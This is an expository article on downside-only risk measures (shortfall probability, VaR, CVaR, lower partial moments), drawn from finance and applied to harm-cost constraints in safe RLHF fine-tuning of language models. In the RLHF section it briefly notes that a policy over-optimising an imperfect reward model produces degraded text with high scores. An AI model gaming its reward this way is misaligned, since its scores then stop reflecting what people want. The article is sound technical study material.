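# Downside-only risk measures for harmful responses in language model fine-tuning

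## Fine-tuning with a score for harm

Downside-only risk measures count only the outcomes on the bad side of a fixed target. They come from finance, where an investor may worry about the chance of a return below some minimum, or about how far below it the return falls, and see no risk in returns above it. Developers of language models can score each answer for harm and train the model to lower the scores. If they use an ordinary average, a very safe answer offsets a harmful one. A downside-only measure counts the harmful answer and gives the safe one no credit for being safer than required. Few papers on language models use the finance names, so readers have to identify the measure from the training formula.

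### From text prediction to a policy

A language model takes a text prompt and generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. The model is therefore a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, which is a probability distribution over responses $y$ for each prompt $x$. The same prompt can yield a harmless response one time and a harmful one the next. Training against harm means moving probability from harmful responses to harmless ones.

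Developers begin with a base model, which has learned to continue text from the web and may not answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that continues a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model on prompts paired with good responses.

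The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt $x$, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response a higher score $R(x,y)$. The usual loss is based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

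The reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy that chases its score too hard produces bad text with high scores. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters among the symptoms. Most implementations therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

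The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows when the policy favours responses that are unlikely under the reference model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, applied the penalty token by token. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty in 2026, though many developers switch it off when they train reasoning models on tasks with checkable answers.

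The policy that maximizes this objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. Training therefore reweights the reference model's distribution over responses, and when $\beta$ is small, the weights depend strongly on $R$.

### Safe RLHF: a separate cost and a limit on its average

A single score works poorly when two aims conflict. A refusal is safe but unhelpful, while a thorough answer to a request for criminal advice is helpful in the narrow sense but harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers judge the two aims separately. The crowdworkers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then ranked responses to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Agreement between annotators was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with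 61.65% for a single overall ranking.

The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The safety data trained a cost model $C(x,y)$, in which a higher score means more harm, with the loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l))\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_w C(x,y_w)) + \log\sigma(s_l C(x,y_l))\big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful response of the pair, and $s$ is $+1$ for a response labelled harmful and $-1$ for one labelled harmless. The ranking term depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score would leave it unchanged. The label terms fix the zero point by pushing the scores of harmful responses above it and those of harmless ones below. Any measure with a fixed target depends on this zero point. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) trained their cost model on rankings alone in *Reinforcement Learning from Human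 Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, so their loss does not fix the zero point.

Even with the labels, a cost of zero only approximately separates safe responses from harmful ones. Over the three rounds of training, the cost models of Dai and colleagues put 95.62%, 84.54% and 85.88% of test responses on the correct side of zero. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the rankings can push the cost of a response labelled safe above zero, because $k$ responses to a prompt supply $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels. Under the label terms, $\sigma(C)$ acts as an estimated probability that annotators would call the response harmful, which is 50% at a cost of 0 and about 95% at a cost of 3. A high cost can therefore reflect near-certainty that a response is harmful, whether the harm is mild or severe.

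Dai and colleagues began by requiring every response the policy can give to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning offers no easy way to guarantee this, so they instead limited the average cost over prompts and responses, $\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le -d$. They set the limit at 0 in the first round and at $-3$ in the second and third. Although they describe $d$ as a control on the probability of harmful responses, a limit on the average restricts that probability only loosely, since a few very low costs can offset several high ones.

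To maximize reward under the limit, they used a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\lambda \ge 0$ that acts as a price on cost:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\; \big[-\mathbb{E}[R] + \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C]+d)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the language model. Training alternates between two steps. The model takes a step toward higher reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and then $\lambda$ goes up if a running average of the cost exceeds the limit and down if it does not. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, call the multiplier a shadow price for harmfulness and show that, for a given $\lambda$, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{(R-\lambda C)/\beta}$.

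That formula rewards extra safety even in responses that are already harmless. Suppose $\lambda/\beta$ is 0.5 and two responses have equal reward, but one has a cost two points lower. The odds of the lower-cost response over the other are then $e$, about 2.7, times what they were under the reference model. The factor is the same whether the cost drops from 3 to 1, where the response is still harmful, or from $-3$ to $-5$, where it was already harmless. Once very safe responses have pulled the average cost under the limit, $\lambda$ falls, which weakens the penalty on the remaining harmful responses. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect safety compensation.

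The method worked well for its time. Crowdworkers judged that Alpaca-7B, the small open model it started from, gave harmful responses to 53.08% of the evaluation prompts. Three rounds of fine-tuning reduced that share to 2.45%. The drop does not measure the effect of the constraint alone, because each round also brought new preference data, and from the second round the researchers added prompts that had drawn harmful responses from the previous model. Their comparison with fixed weights on the cost is more informative. They trained models on $R - \nu C$ with seven values of $\nu$ between 0.01 and 100, and in evaluations by GPT-4, none matched the adaptive multiplier on helpfulness and harmlessness together. Both approaches used the plain cost score, however, so the comparison doesn't show whether some other function of the cost would have done better.

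Recent work still uses this setting. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reuses both the cost model that the Safe RLHF team released and the limit on average cost. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps the constrained formulation and also requires every policy run during training, including those run only to gather feedback, to stay within the limits.

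### Every penalty is a weighting of responses

Suppose a developer replaces the cost $C$ with some penalty $f(C)$ and trains the model to lower its average. For one prompt the average is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, f(C(x,y))$. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. This gives the policy-gradient identity:

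$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[f(C)] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(C)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction that moves the parameters to make response $y$ more likely. The gradient of the average penalty is the average of these directions, each multiplied by $f(C)$. To lower the penalty, the optimizer steps in the opposite direction, so responses with a large $f(C)$ lose probability. The algorithm estimates the gradient by sampling responses, scoring them, applying $f$ to the scores and averaging the weighted directions. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that this estimator doesn't need the gradient of the function being averaged, so $f$ may have jumps. For example, the penalty can be 1 for every harmful response and 0 for every other response.

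Only the differences between weights affect the expected gradient. The average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the policy's responses is zero, so subtracting the same constant from every weight leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Suppose three equally likely responses have costs of $-6$, $-1$ and 4. Their average is $-1$, which meets a limit of zero. With $f(C)=C$, subtracting the average leaves weights of $-5$, 0 and 5, so training moves probability from the harmful response to the safest one, and the response at $-1$ gains nothing. With the rectified cost, $f(C)=\max(C,0)$, the raw weights are 0, 0 and 4, and subtracting their average leaves $-4/3$, $-4/3$ and $8/3$. The harmful response still loses probability, but the two safe ones gain equally, because the rectified cost does not distinguish among safe responses. In a real model, responses share parameters, so changing the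 probability of one also affects others.

The identity assumes that $f$ does not change with the policy. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) gives the general version, which adds the average of $\nabla_\theta f$. This term is zero when the target is fixed. If the target is the policy's mean cost, the term is still zero for the variance, because deviations from the mean average to zero. It does not cancel for the semivariance, which counts only deviations on one side of the mean.

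### Signs, quantiles and tails

In finance, where higher returns are better, the shortfall of a return $r$ below a target $t$ is $\max(t-r,0)$. In fine-tuning, where lower costs are better, the matching quantity is the excess of a cost $C$ over the target, $\max(C-t,0)$. Replacing $r$ with $-C$ and $t$ with $-t$ turns the first formula into the second. With this change of sign, the lower partial moments used in finance, which average a power of the shortfall, describe the upper end of a distribution of costs.

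The quantile at level $q$ is the value that a fraction $q$ of outcomes do not exceed. Value-at-risk (VaR) is a quantile near the bad end. If $\alpha$ is the fraction of worst outcomes studied, the VaR of a cost is its quantile at level $1-\alpha$, which a fraction $\alpha$ of responses exceed. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost within that worst fraction. Some papers write the level as 0.1 and others as 0.9 for the same tail. In work on returns, such as *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026), the worst outcomes are the lowest values.

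*Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) estimates the VaR from a sample of $n$ costs by sorting them and taking one value. For 20 responses and $\alpha = 10\%$, this is the 18th smallest cost. If that cost is 1 and the two above it are 3 and 7, the VaR is 1 and the CVaR is 5. If the worst response had a cost of 70 instead of 7, the VaR would still be 1, but the CVaR would rise to 36.5.

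Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that CVaR can also come out of a minimization:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\nu \Big\{\nu + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(C-\nu,0)]\Big\}.$$

The VaR is a value of $\nu$ that achieves the minimum. In the example, the minimum is $1 + 10 \times (2+6)/20 = 5$. The formula lets the policy-gradient identity apply to CVaR. For a smooth distribution of costs, the weight on a response is $\max(C-\mathrm{VaR},0)/\alpha$. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) likewise derives the gradient as an average over the tail alone. CVaR therefore weights responses much as the rectified cost does, except that its threshold changes with the policy. If all 20 responses were harmless, the rectified cost would be zero and training would not make any of them less likely, but CVaR would still reduce the probability of the two with the highest costs.

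### Three meanings of "per response"

Papers on safe fine-tuning often promise safety for each response, each sample or each prompt. These phrases can refer to three different things.

Peng and colleagues penalize each response before averaging, using the mean rectified cost $\mathbb{E}[\max(C,0)]$. Pandit and colleagues rectify only after averaging, so their penalty is $\max(\mathbb{E}[C]-d,\,0)$, where $d$ is the upper limit on the average cost. For the costs $-6$, $-1$ and 4 and a limit of zero, the first penalty is $4/3$ and the second is 0. Pandit and colleagues say that their method enforces safety in expectation rather than per sample, because per-sample enforcement would require a brittle worst-case constraint over all possible responses. Averaging the rectified cost needs only samples, so it avoids a worst-case search, but with any finite penalty weight it does not guarantee that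 every response is safe. The average reaches zero only if harmful responses have zero probability, which Peng and colleagues consider very hard, if not impossible, to achieve.

Another option is to limit the expected harm score for each prompt separately, for example by requiring $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[C(x,y)] \le 0$ for every $x$. Safe answers to a cooking prompt can then no longer offset harmful answers to a weapons prompt, though safe answers to the same weapons prompt still can. Checking this limit requires sampling several responses to every prompt.

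The remaining option is to limit the average over the pool of all prompts and responses, as Safe RLHF does with its expected-cost constraint. Whether a policy meets this limit depends on the mix of prompts, and a developer could lower the average by adding harmless prompts without changing any existing response. Limits on the share of harmful responses have the same weakness. Suppose a policy gives ten responses to each of 100 prompts, and 20 of the 1,000 responses are harmful. The policy meets a pooled limit of 2% even if all 20 come from two prompts that it answers harmfully every time. It would violate a 2% limit within each prompt on both of those prompts. For CVaR, the choice between pooling responses and treating each prompt separately determines which responses enter the tail. The worst tenth of this pool contains all 20 harmful responses, while the worst tenth within each prompt is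 one response per prompt, and 98 of those 100 responses are harmless.

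## Roy's safety-first rule and the probability of a shortfall

Finance has had a downside-only rule since A. D. Roy published *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* in Econometrica (1952). Roy's investor sets a disaster level $d$, such as the wealth below which a firm goes bankrupt, and picks the portfolio least likely to end below it. For a return $R$, this means minimizing $P(R<d)$, the shortfall probability with target $d$. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2014) treat this as the lower partial moment of order zero, which counts every outcome below the target as one, however far below it lies. Roy also required the expected final wealth to be at least the disaster level, as Chiu, Wong and Li (2012) point out in *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*. Many later writers dropped that condition, which greatly changed the strategies they derived.

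### From a probability to a ratio

An investor who knows only the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of a return cannot compute the probability of disaster, but can bound it. Roy used Chebyshev's inequality, by which the probability of landing at least $k$ away from the mean is at most $s^2/k^2$. If $m>d$, every return at or below $d$ lies at least $m-d$ below the mean, so

$$P(R\le d)\;\le\; P(|R-m|\ge m-d)\;\le\;\frac{s^2}{(m-d)^2}.$$

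The bound is the inverse square of $(m-d)/s$, the number of standard deviations between the mean and the disaster level, so the portfolio with the largest ratio has the smallest bound. Browne (1999), in *The Risks and Rewards of Minimizing Shortfall Probability*, notes that this criterion is close to the mean-variance approach, which Harry Markowitz published in the same year as Roy's rule.

Suppose an investor regards a loss of more than 10% as a disaster, so $d=-10\%$. Portfolio A has a mean return of 6% and a standard deviation of 8%, which gives a ratio of $16/8=2$ and a bound of 25%. Portfolio B has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 16%, which gives a ratio of 1.25 and a bound of 64%. The investor picks A because its bound is lower. The bounds are loose. If returns follow a normal distribution, the probabilities of disaster are 2.3% for A and 10.6% for B. The ranking stays the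 same because the probability then depends only on the ratio.

The choice depends heavily on $d$. An investor who regards any return under 4% as a disaster picks B, because its ratio is now 0.375, compared with 0.25 for A. A high target can therefore lead a safety-first investor to choose the riskier portfolio.

### Telser, Kataoka, and Arzac and Bawa

Roy's rule gives no weight to how much the investor earns above the disaster level. Telser's rule, from *Safety First and Hedging* (1955), maximizes the mean return subject to a limit $\alpha$ on the probability of disaster. Kataoka's rule, from 1963, fixes the probability at $\alpha$ and maximizes the $\alpha$-quantile of the return. When portfolios A and B have normal returns, the rules can rank them differently.

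| Rule | What the investor fixes | What the investor optimizes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy | $d=-10\%$ | Lowest probability of disaster | A (2.3% against 10.6%) |
| Telser | $d=-10\%$, $\alpha=15\%$ | Highest mean within the limit | B (both qualify, and B has the higher mean) |
| Kataoka | $\alpha=5\%$ | Highest 5% quantile | A (−7.2% against −16.3%) |

Arzac and Bawa (1977) also considered an investor who maximizes expected return under a downside limit. *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk* explains that they used VaR as the risk measure. For a continuous distribution, their limit is the same as Telser's, because at most a fraction $\alpha$ of returns fall below $d$ exactly when the $\alpha$-quantile is at least $d$.

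Operations researchers call such a limit a chance constraint. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper developed chance-constrained programming in the late 1950s for planning problems with uncertain quantities. Machol and Lerner (1969), in *Risk, Ruin and Investment Analysis*, showed that an investor who defines risk as the probability of loss faces a problem of this type. *Safety-First Rules under Chance-Constrained Linear Programming* (1969) combined chance-constrained programming with Chebyshev-type bounds to find tolerance levels that depend little on the shape of the distribution. Researchers have since applied chance constraints to language models.

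### Severity and the axioms of expected utility

The main objection to Roy's rule is that it doesn't account for how far the return falls below the disaster level $d$. With $d=-10\%$, an investor following the rule would choose a 4.9% chance of losing everything over a 5% chance of losing 11%.

Economists also object that safety-first rules conflict with expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, in which a person assigns a utility to each level of wealth and maximizes the average. The conflict is mild for Roy's own rule, because minimizing $P(W<d)$, where $W$ is final wealth, is the same as maximizing the average of a utility that equals 0 below $d$ and 1 from $d$ upward. Levy and Sarnat (1972) therefore presented the rule as an expected-utility principle in *Safety First*. This utility is strange, though, because it implies that an investor who has reached $d$ has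 no use for more money.

Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, showed that Telser's fixed limit $\alpha$ on the probability of disaster violates two axioms of expected utility theory, continuity and independence. It violates continuity because, if the limit is 5%, no increase in expected wealth, however large, can make up for a rise in that probability to 5.1%.

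Under independence, adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options does not change their ranking. Suppose cash returns 3% with no chance of disaster, and a fund has a mean return of 12% and a 6% chance of disaster. The fund breaks the 5% limit, so the investor takes cash. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the investor gets the asset they chose or gets cash whatever they chose. Choosing the fund then gives a mean return of 7.5% and a 3% chance of disaster, which is within the limit, so the investor prefers the fund. This reversal violates independence, because the coin toss added the same chance of cash to both options.

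An investor who cares only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin, and who accepts the axioms, must maximize $E(W)+c\,P(W<s)$ for some negative $c$, where $s$ here is the survival level. Arzac took this result from Markowitz. It amounts to a fixed fine for ending below $s$, on top of the money lost. Arzac then gave an example in which a chance constraint selects a portfolio that no such investor would choose. As the permitted probability of ruin rises, the constraint selects three portfolios in turn:

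- expected wealth of 0.89 with a 35% chance of ruin
- expected wealth of 0.97 with a 55% chance of ruin
- expected wealth of 1.12 with a 75% chance of ruin

Tossing a coin to choose between the portfolios with 35% and 75% chances of ruin gives the same 55% chance of ruin as the middle portfolio, and expected wealth of 1.005. So at least one of those two portfolios is better than the middle one, whatever the size of the fine. This difficulty disappears when returns are normally distributed and mean wealth exceeds the survival level, but Arzac observed that the chance constraint then yields the same set of portfolios as mean-variance analysis.

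### When crossing the line is itself the harm

Defenders of safety-first reply that some thresholds are real. Arzac, citing Roy, describes a survival level below which investors must drastically change how they live or operate, as in bankruptcy. A firm that narrowly misses a debt payment may lose nearly as much as one that misses it by a large amount, and the fixed fine $c$ represents that loss. An investor whose utility includes this fine, and who starts at or above the survival level, refuses any fair bet that carries a chance of ruin.

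Under Roy's rule, an investor who starts below the disaster level seeks risk. Markowitz considered this a defect of the utility function. Arzac disagreed, arguing that a gamble may be better than no change for someone trying to reach subsistence, and cited research on Pakistani farmers and American oil wildcatters.

Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, objected that expected utility theory, as people usually apply it, limits what they may sacrifice to prevent a catastrophe, and that this limit falls in proportion to the catastrophe's probability. Someone who finds the limit too low has a reason to treat safety separately. In practice, people seem to combine expected utility with safety-first. Chiu, Wong and Zhao, in *Dynamic Safety First Expected Utility Model*, cite experiments by Levy and Levy (2009) in which safety-first played an important role in people's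 decisions but could not explain them alone.

The defence holds only to the extent that the harm comes from crossing the threshold. Bankruptcy can justify a large fixed penalty, but a creditor still cares whether the firm can repay 90% of its debts or 10%. Roy's probability of a shortfall omits that difference, but Arzac's utility includes it because it also counts the money lost.

### Why minimizing the probability can require leverage

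In Roy's model, the investor chooses a portfolio once and holds it. An investor who can trade continuously has many more ways to lower the probability of a shortfall, some of them dangerous.

Chiu, Wong and Li studied what happens when such an investor drops Roy's condition on expected wealth. If the investor can already reach $d$ with riskless assets, the problem is trivial, since they need only hold those assets. Otherwise, holding only riskless assets guarantees a shortfall, so the investor has to take risks to reach the target, which calls for a highly leveraged strategy.

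Browne (1997), in *Reaching Goals by a Deadline*, showed that maximizing the probability of reaching a given wealth by a deadline is equivalent to buying a digital option, which pays a fixed amount if the stock finishes above a set price (the strike) and nothing otherwise. The investor wants to end with exactly the target in as many cases as the money will cover, because wealth beyond the target, or left over when the target is missed, does not raise the probability of reaching it.

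Suppose an investor has 90 and needs 100 in a year. The interest rate is zero, and a stock priced at 100 has an expected growth rate of 6% and a volatility of 20% a year. In the standard Black–Scholes model, 90 buys an option that pays 100 if the stock finishes above about 76. The investor then has a 94.3% chance of reaching the target and a 5.7% chance of losing everything. Expected wealth is 94.3, below the disaster level of 100, so Roy's original condition rules out this strategy.

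The leverage appears when the investor reproduces the option by trading the stock. At the start, the investor holds about 88 of the 90 in stock and borrows nothing. But if the stock is at the strike with one trading day left, the position is worth about 50, and a small price move determines whether it will pay 100 or nothing. To follow the option's value, the investor must then hold almost 3,200 in stock, more than 60 times the investor's wealth. Browne and Kosowski describe this instability in *Drawdown Minimization* and note that strategies that minimize the expected shortfall reduce it, because they reproduce ordinary put options, whose payoffs have no jump.

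Even with the condition on expected wealth restored, Chiu, Wong and Li found that the usual Lagrangian method was ill-posed. They obtained a solution only after also capping the funding level, an idea they took from pension regulation.

Safety-first criteria can also produce overly cautious portfolios. *Portfolio selection with heavy tails* reports that these criteria often select only bonds, because stock returns have fatter tails than bond returns. A more accurate approximation of the tails produced a balanced mix of stocks and bonds.

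### Why a VaR limit can enlarge the worst losses

A limit on shortfall probability can cause problems even for an investor who cares about more than the threshold. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) models a manager who maximizes the expected utility of final wealth while keeping the probability of ending below a floor to at most $\alpha$. The manager trades in a complete market, and so can buy wealth separately for each future state of the world. Wealth in a crash is expensive relative to the crash's probability because everyone wants it then.

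A three-state example reproduces their mechanism. The manager has 100 to spend and logarithmic utility, so without a limit the manager would spend on each state in proportion to its probability. The VaR limit allows at most a 5% probability that wealth falls below the floor of 90.

| | Good market | Weak market | Crash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probability | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Price today of 1 paid in that state | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
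| Final wealth with no limit | 166.7 | 83.3 | 31.3 |
| Final wealth with the VaR limit | 155.8 | 90.0 | 29.2 |
| Final wealth with a limit on expected loss | 140.0 | 90.0 | 58.8 |

Without a limit, the manager ends below the floor half the time. To comply with the VaR limit, the manager must raise wealth in the weak market to 90. The limit allows a shortfall in the crash, where protection costs the most per unit of probability, so the manager leaves the crash uninsured. Because the budget is fixed, the money for extra protection in the weak market comes out of the other two states, and wealth in the crash falls from 31.3 to 29.2. Complying with the limit therefore cuts the probability of a shortfall from 50% to 5% but makes the worst loss larger.

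Basak and Shapiro proved the general version. The manager fully insures the intermediate states but not the worst states, which have a total probability of exactly $\alpha$. Under standard assumptions about risk aversion and prices, expected losses in those worst states are at least as large as for a manager with no limit. At the edge of the uninsured region, final wealth drops from the floor to well below it. Like the digital option, this drop gives the manager a reason to take more risk. When the deadline is close and the market is near that edge, the manager holds more stock than an unconstrained manager would, in the hope of getting back to the floor.

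They proposed limiting the price-weighted average of the shortfall, $\max(\text{floor}-W,0)$, instead of its probability. The last row of the table sets this limit at 5. A deeper loss now counts more toward the limit, so the manager buys partial protection against the crash. In their model, this manager never loses more in the worst states than an unconstrained manager does, and never holds more stock.

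Basak and Shapiro report that losses in the worst states were often two to ten times as large under a VaR limit as under a limit on expected loss. In the same calculations, the VaR limit raised these losses by only 1% to 10% compared with having no limit. Most of the gap between the two limits arose because the expected-loss limit reduced losses in those states.

The result also depends on the market. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added price jumps to the model and found that the manager moved toward full insurance, which reduced the problem. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg studied a whole economy containing VaR managers and found that these managers tended to reduce market volatility but in some cases raised the probability of extreme losses.

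### Every harmful response costs the same

For a language model with a cost score $C$ and a target of zero, Roy's rule becomes a penalty of 1 for every response with $C>0$ and 0 for every other response. A response at 0.1 and a response at 8 receive the same penalty. Making a response milder reduces its penalty only if its score falls to zero or below.

When this penalty replaces the cost score in the Safe RLHF objective, the best policy for a given $\lambda$ gives each response a probability proportional to

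$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(R(x,y)-\lambda \mathbf{1}[C(x,y)>0])/\beta},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[C>0]$ is the penalty. With $\lambda/\beta=3$, the weight of every harmful response shrinks to about a twentieth. The odds between two harmful responses to the same prompt do not change at all. If the reward model prefers detailed answers, a detailed set of dangerous instructions keeps its advantage over a vague one.

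Basak and Shapiro's result applies only partly here. Their manager protects wealth in one state by giving it up in another, whereas a policy can make some responses safe without making others worse. In the formula above, the penalty never makes a harmful response more likely, but this is not guaranteed in a real network, where responses share parameters.

The uneven protection does carry over. Suppose that without the penalty a policy would answer one prompt harmfully half the time and another 99% of the time, because the safe answers to the second prompt earn much less reward. With $\lambda/\beta=3$, the harmful share falls to about 5% on the first prompt but only to 83% on the second. The remaining harm is concentrated on the prompts where answering safely gives up the most reward, much as the manager's losses are concentrated in the states where insurance is most expensive. Whether harm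 is also most severe on those prompts depends on the reward model and the data. Weighting responses by VaR, which also ignores how bad the worst responses are, has performed poorly in experiments on language models.

Penalizing all shortfalls equally suits harms that are complete once they occur, such as revealing a password. It may also suit a cost model like the one in Safe RLHF, whose high scores can reflect certainty that a response is harmful as well as severity. For advice that ranges from slightly careless to lethal, it ignores differences in severity that a developer would want to use.

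Roy's Chebyshev bound is a poor substitute for the probability of a harmful response, because variance also counts deviations on the safe side. Suppose half of one policy's responses have a cost of −1 and half have a cost of −9. None is harmful, but the bound is 64%. Another policy has 98% of its responses at −2 and 2% at +2, and its bound is about 9%. A developer who minimized the bound would choose the second policy, even though 2% of its responses are harmful.

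## Fishburn's below-target model and lower partial moments

Harry Markowitz based portfolio theory on the variance, the average squared deviation of a return from its mean. A return far above the mean adds as much to the variance as a return equally far below it. In 1959 Markowitz proposed the semivariance, which counts only the squared deviations on the downside. He considered it the more plausible measure of risk, according to *Mean-Semivariance Behavior*. Berkelaar and Kouwenberg (2000), in *Dynamic Asset Allocation and Downside-Risk Aversion*, explain that he could not overcome its mathematical difficulties, which arise because the formula is not differentiable everywhere.

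V. S. Bawa in 1975 and Peter Fishburn in 1977 placed the semivariance in a larger family. For a return $R$ and a target $t$, the lower partial moment of order $n$ is

$$\mathrm{LPM}_n(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(t-R,\,0)^n\big].$$

Returns at or above the target add nothing to a lower partial moment. The moment of order zero is the shortfall probability that Roy's investor minimizes, order one is the average shortfall, and order two is the semivariance about the target. As the order grows without limit, only the worst possible outcome matters. Berkelaar and Kouwenberg call the order-one moment "expected shortfall". Other writers use that name for CVaR, which averages over only the worst fraction of outcomes instead of all of them.

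The order can change which of two investments looks safer. Suppose the target is 0%. A risky bond has a 98% chance of returning 5% and a 2% chance of losing 45%. A fund is equally likely to return 11% or lose 3%. Both have a mean return of 4% and a standard deviation of 7%.

| Measure | Bond | Fund | Lower risk |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Variance | 49 | 49 | Tie |
| Order 0: shortfall probability | 2% | 50% | Bond |
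| Order 1: average shortfall | 0.9 | 1.5 | Bond |
| Order 2: semivariance about the target | 40.5 | 4.5 | Fund |

The ranking changes at an order of about 1.19, above which the size of the bond's loss counts for more than its rarity.

### Fishburn's utility function

In Fishburn's model an investor prefers one option to another if its mean is at least as high and its partial moment at least as low, with a strict advantage on one of the two. This rule leaves many pairs unranked. An investor who trades the two off at a fixed rate $k$ can rank every pair by maximizing $\mathbb{E}[R] - k\,\mathrm{LPM}_n(t)$. Both terms are averages over the same returns, so their difference is the average of a single function:

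$$u(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge t,\\ x - k\,(t-x)^n & \text{if } x < t.\end{cases}$$

The investor therefore maximizes expected utility, where utility is linear above the target and has an added penalty below it. Chow (2025) explains in *Risk Measures and Portfolio Choices for Gain-Loss Dependent Objectives* that Bawa made the same point for orders one and two.

The shape of the curve below the target determines the investor's attitude to risk there. For $n>0$ its second derivative is $-k\,n(n-1)(t-x)^{n-2}$. When the order $n$ is below one, this is positive, so the curve is convex and the investor seeks risk. Each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before, which makes it attractive to gamble on escaping the loss altogether. At order one the second derivative is zero and the investor is risk-neutral. Above order one it is negative, so each further unit of loss hurts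 more and the investor avoids risk.

*Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns* (Laughhunn, Payne and Crum, 1980) isolates this effect with a choice between a certain loss of \$10 and an even chance of losing nothing or \$20. With a target of zero, the certain loss has a partial moment of $10^n$ and the gamble has $\tfrac12 \cdot 20^n$, which is $2^{n-1}$ times as large. At order one half, the moments are 3.2 and 2.2, so the investor gambles. At order one, both are 10. At order two, they are 100 and 200, so the investor accepts the certain loss. The weight $k$ does not affect the choice, because both options have the same mean.

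At order one, the investor is risk-neutral only for gambles that stay on one side of the target. The utility has a slope of $1+k$ below the target and 1 above it, so an investor exactly at the target refuses an even bet to win or lose \$10, because taking the bet gives an average utility $5k$ lower than declining it. At order two, the slope changes smoothly at the target, and very small shortfalls add almost no extra penalty.

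### Comparing every target at once

A partial moment requires a target, and two investors may reasonably choose different ones. Stochastic dominance avoids this choice by comparing the options at every target. A return $X$ dominates $Y$ in the first degree if its shortfall probability is no higher than that of $Y$ at any target, and lower at some target. It dominates in the second degree if the same holds for the average shortfall. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (2000), in *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models*, give the general rule: comparing partial moments of order $k$ at every target yields dominance of degree $k+1$. (Here $k$ is an order, not the weight in Fishburn's utility.)

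Each degree corresponds to a class of people who would all accept its ranking. Unser (1998) presents Bawa's version of these results in *Lower Partial Moments as Measures of Perceived Risk*.

| Partial moment compared at every target | Degree of dominance | Who accepts the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | First | Everyone who prefers more to less |
| Order 1 | Second | Everyone who also avoids risk |
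| Order 2 | Third | Everyone who also likes a long upper tail |

For third-degree dominance, Bawa added the condition that the dominant option must have at least as high a mean. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove that this condition follows when the comparison covers every target on the real line. The condition is needed when the comparison stops at the highest possible return.

Dominance in one degree implies dominance in the next, but the reverse does not hold, and in many pairs neither option dominates. The bond has a lower average shortfall than the fund at a target of 0%, but at a target of −3% the fund's average shortfall is zero and the bond's is 0.84. Neither dominates in the second degree, so risk-averse investors can disagree about which is better.

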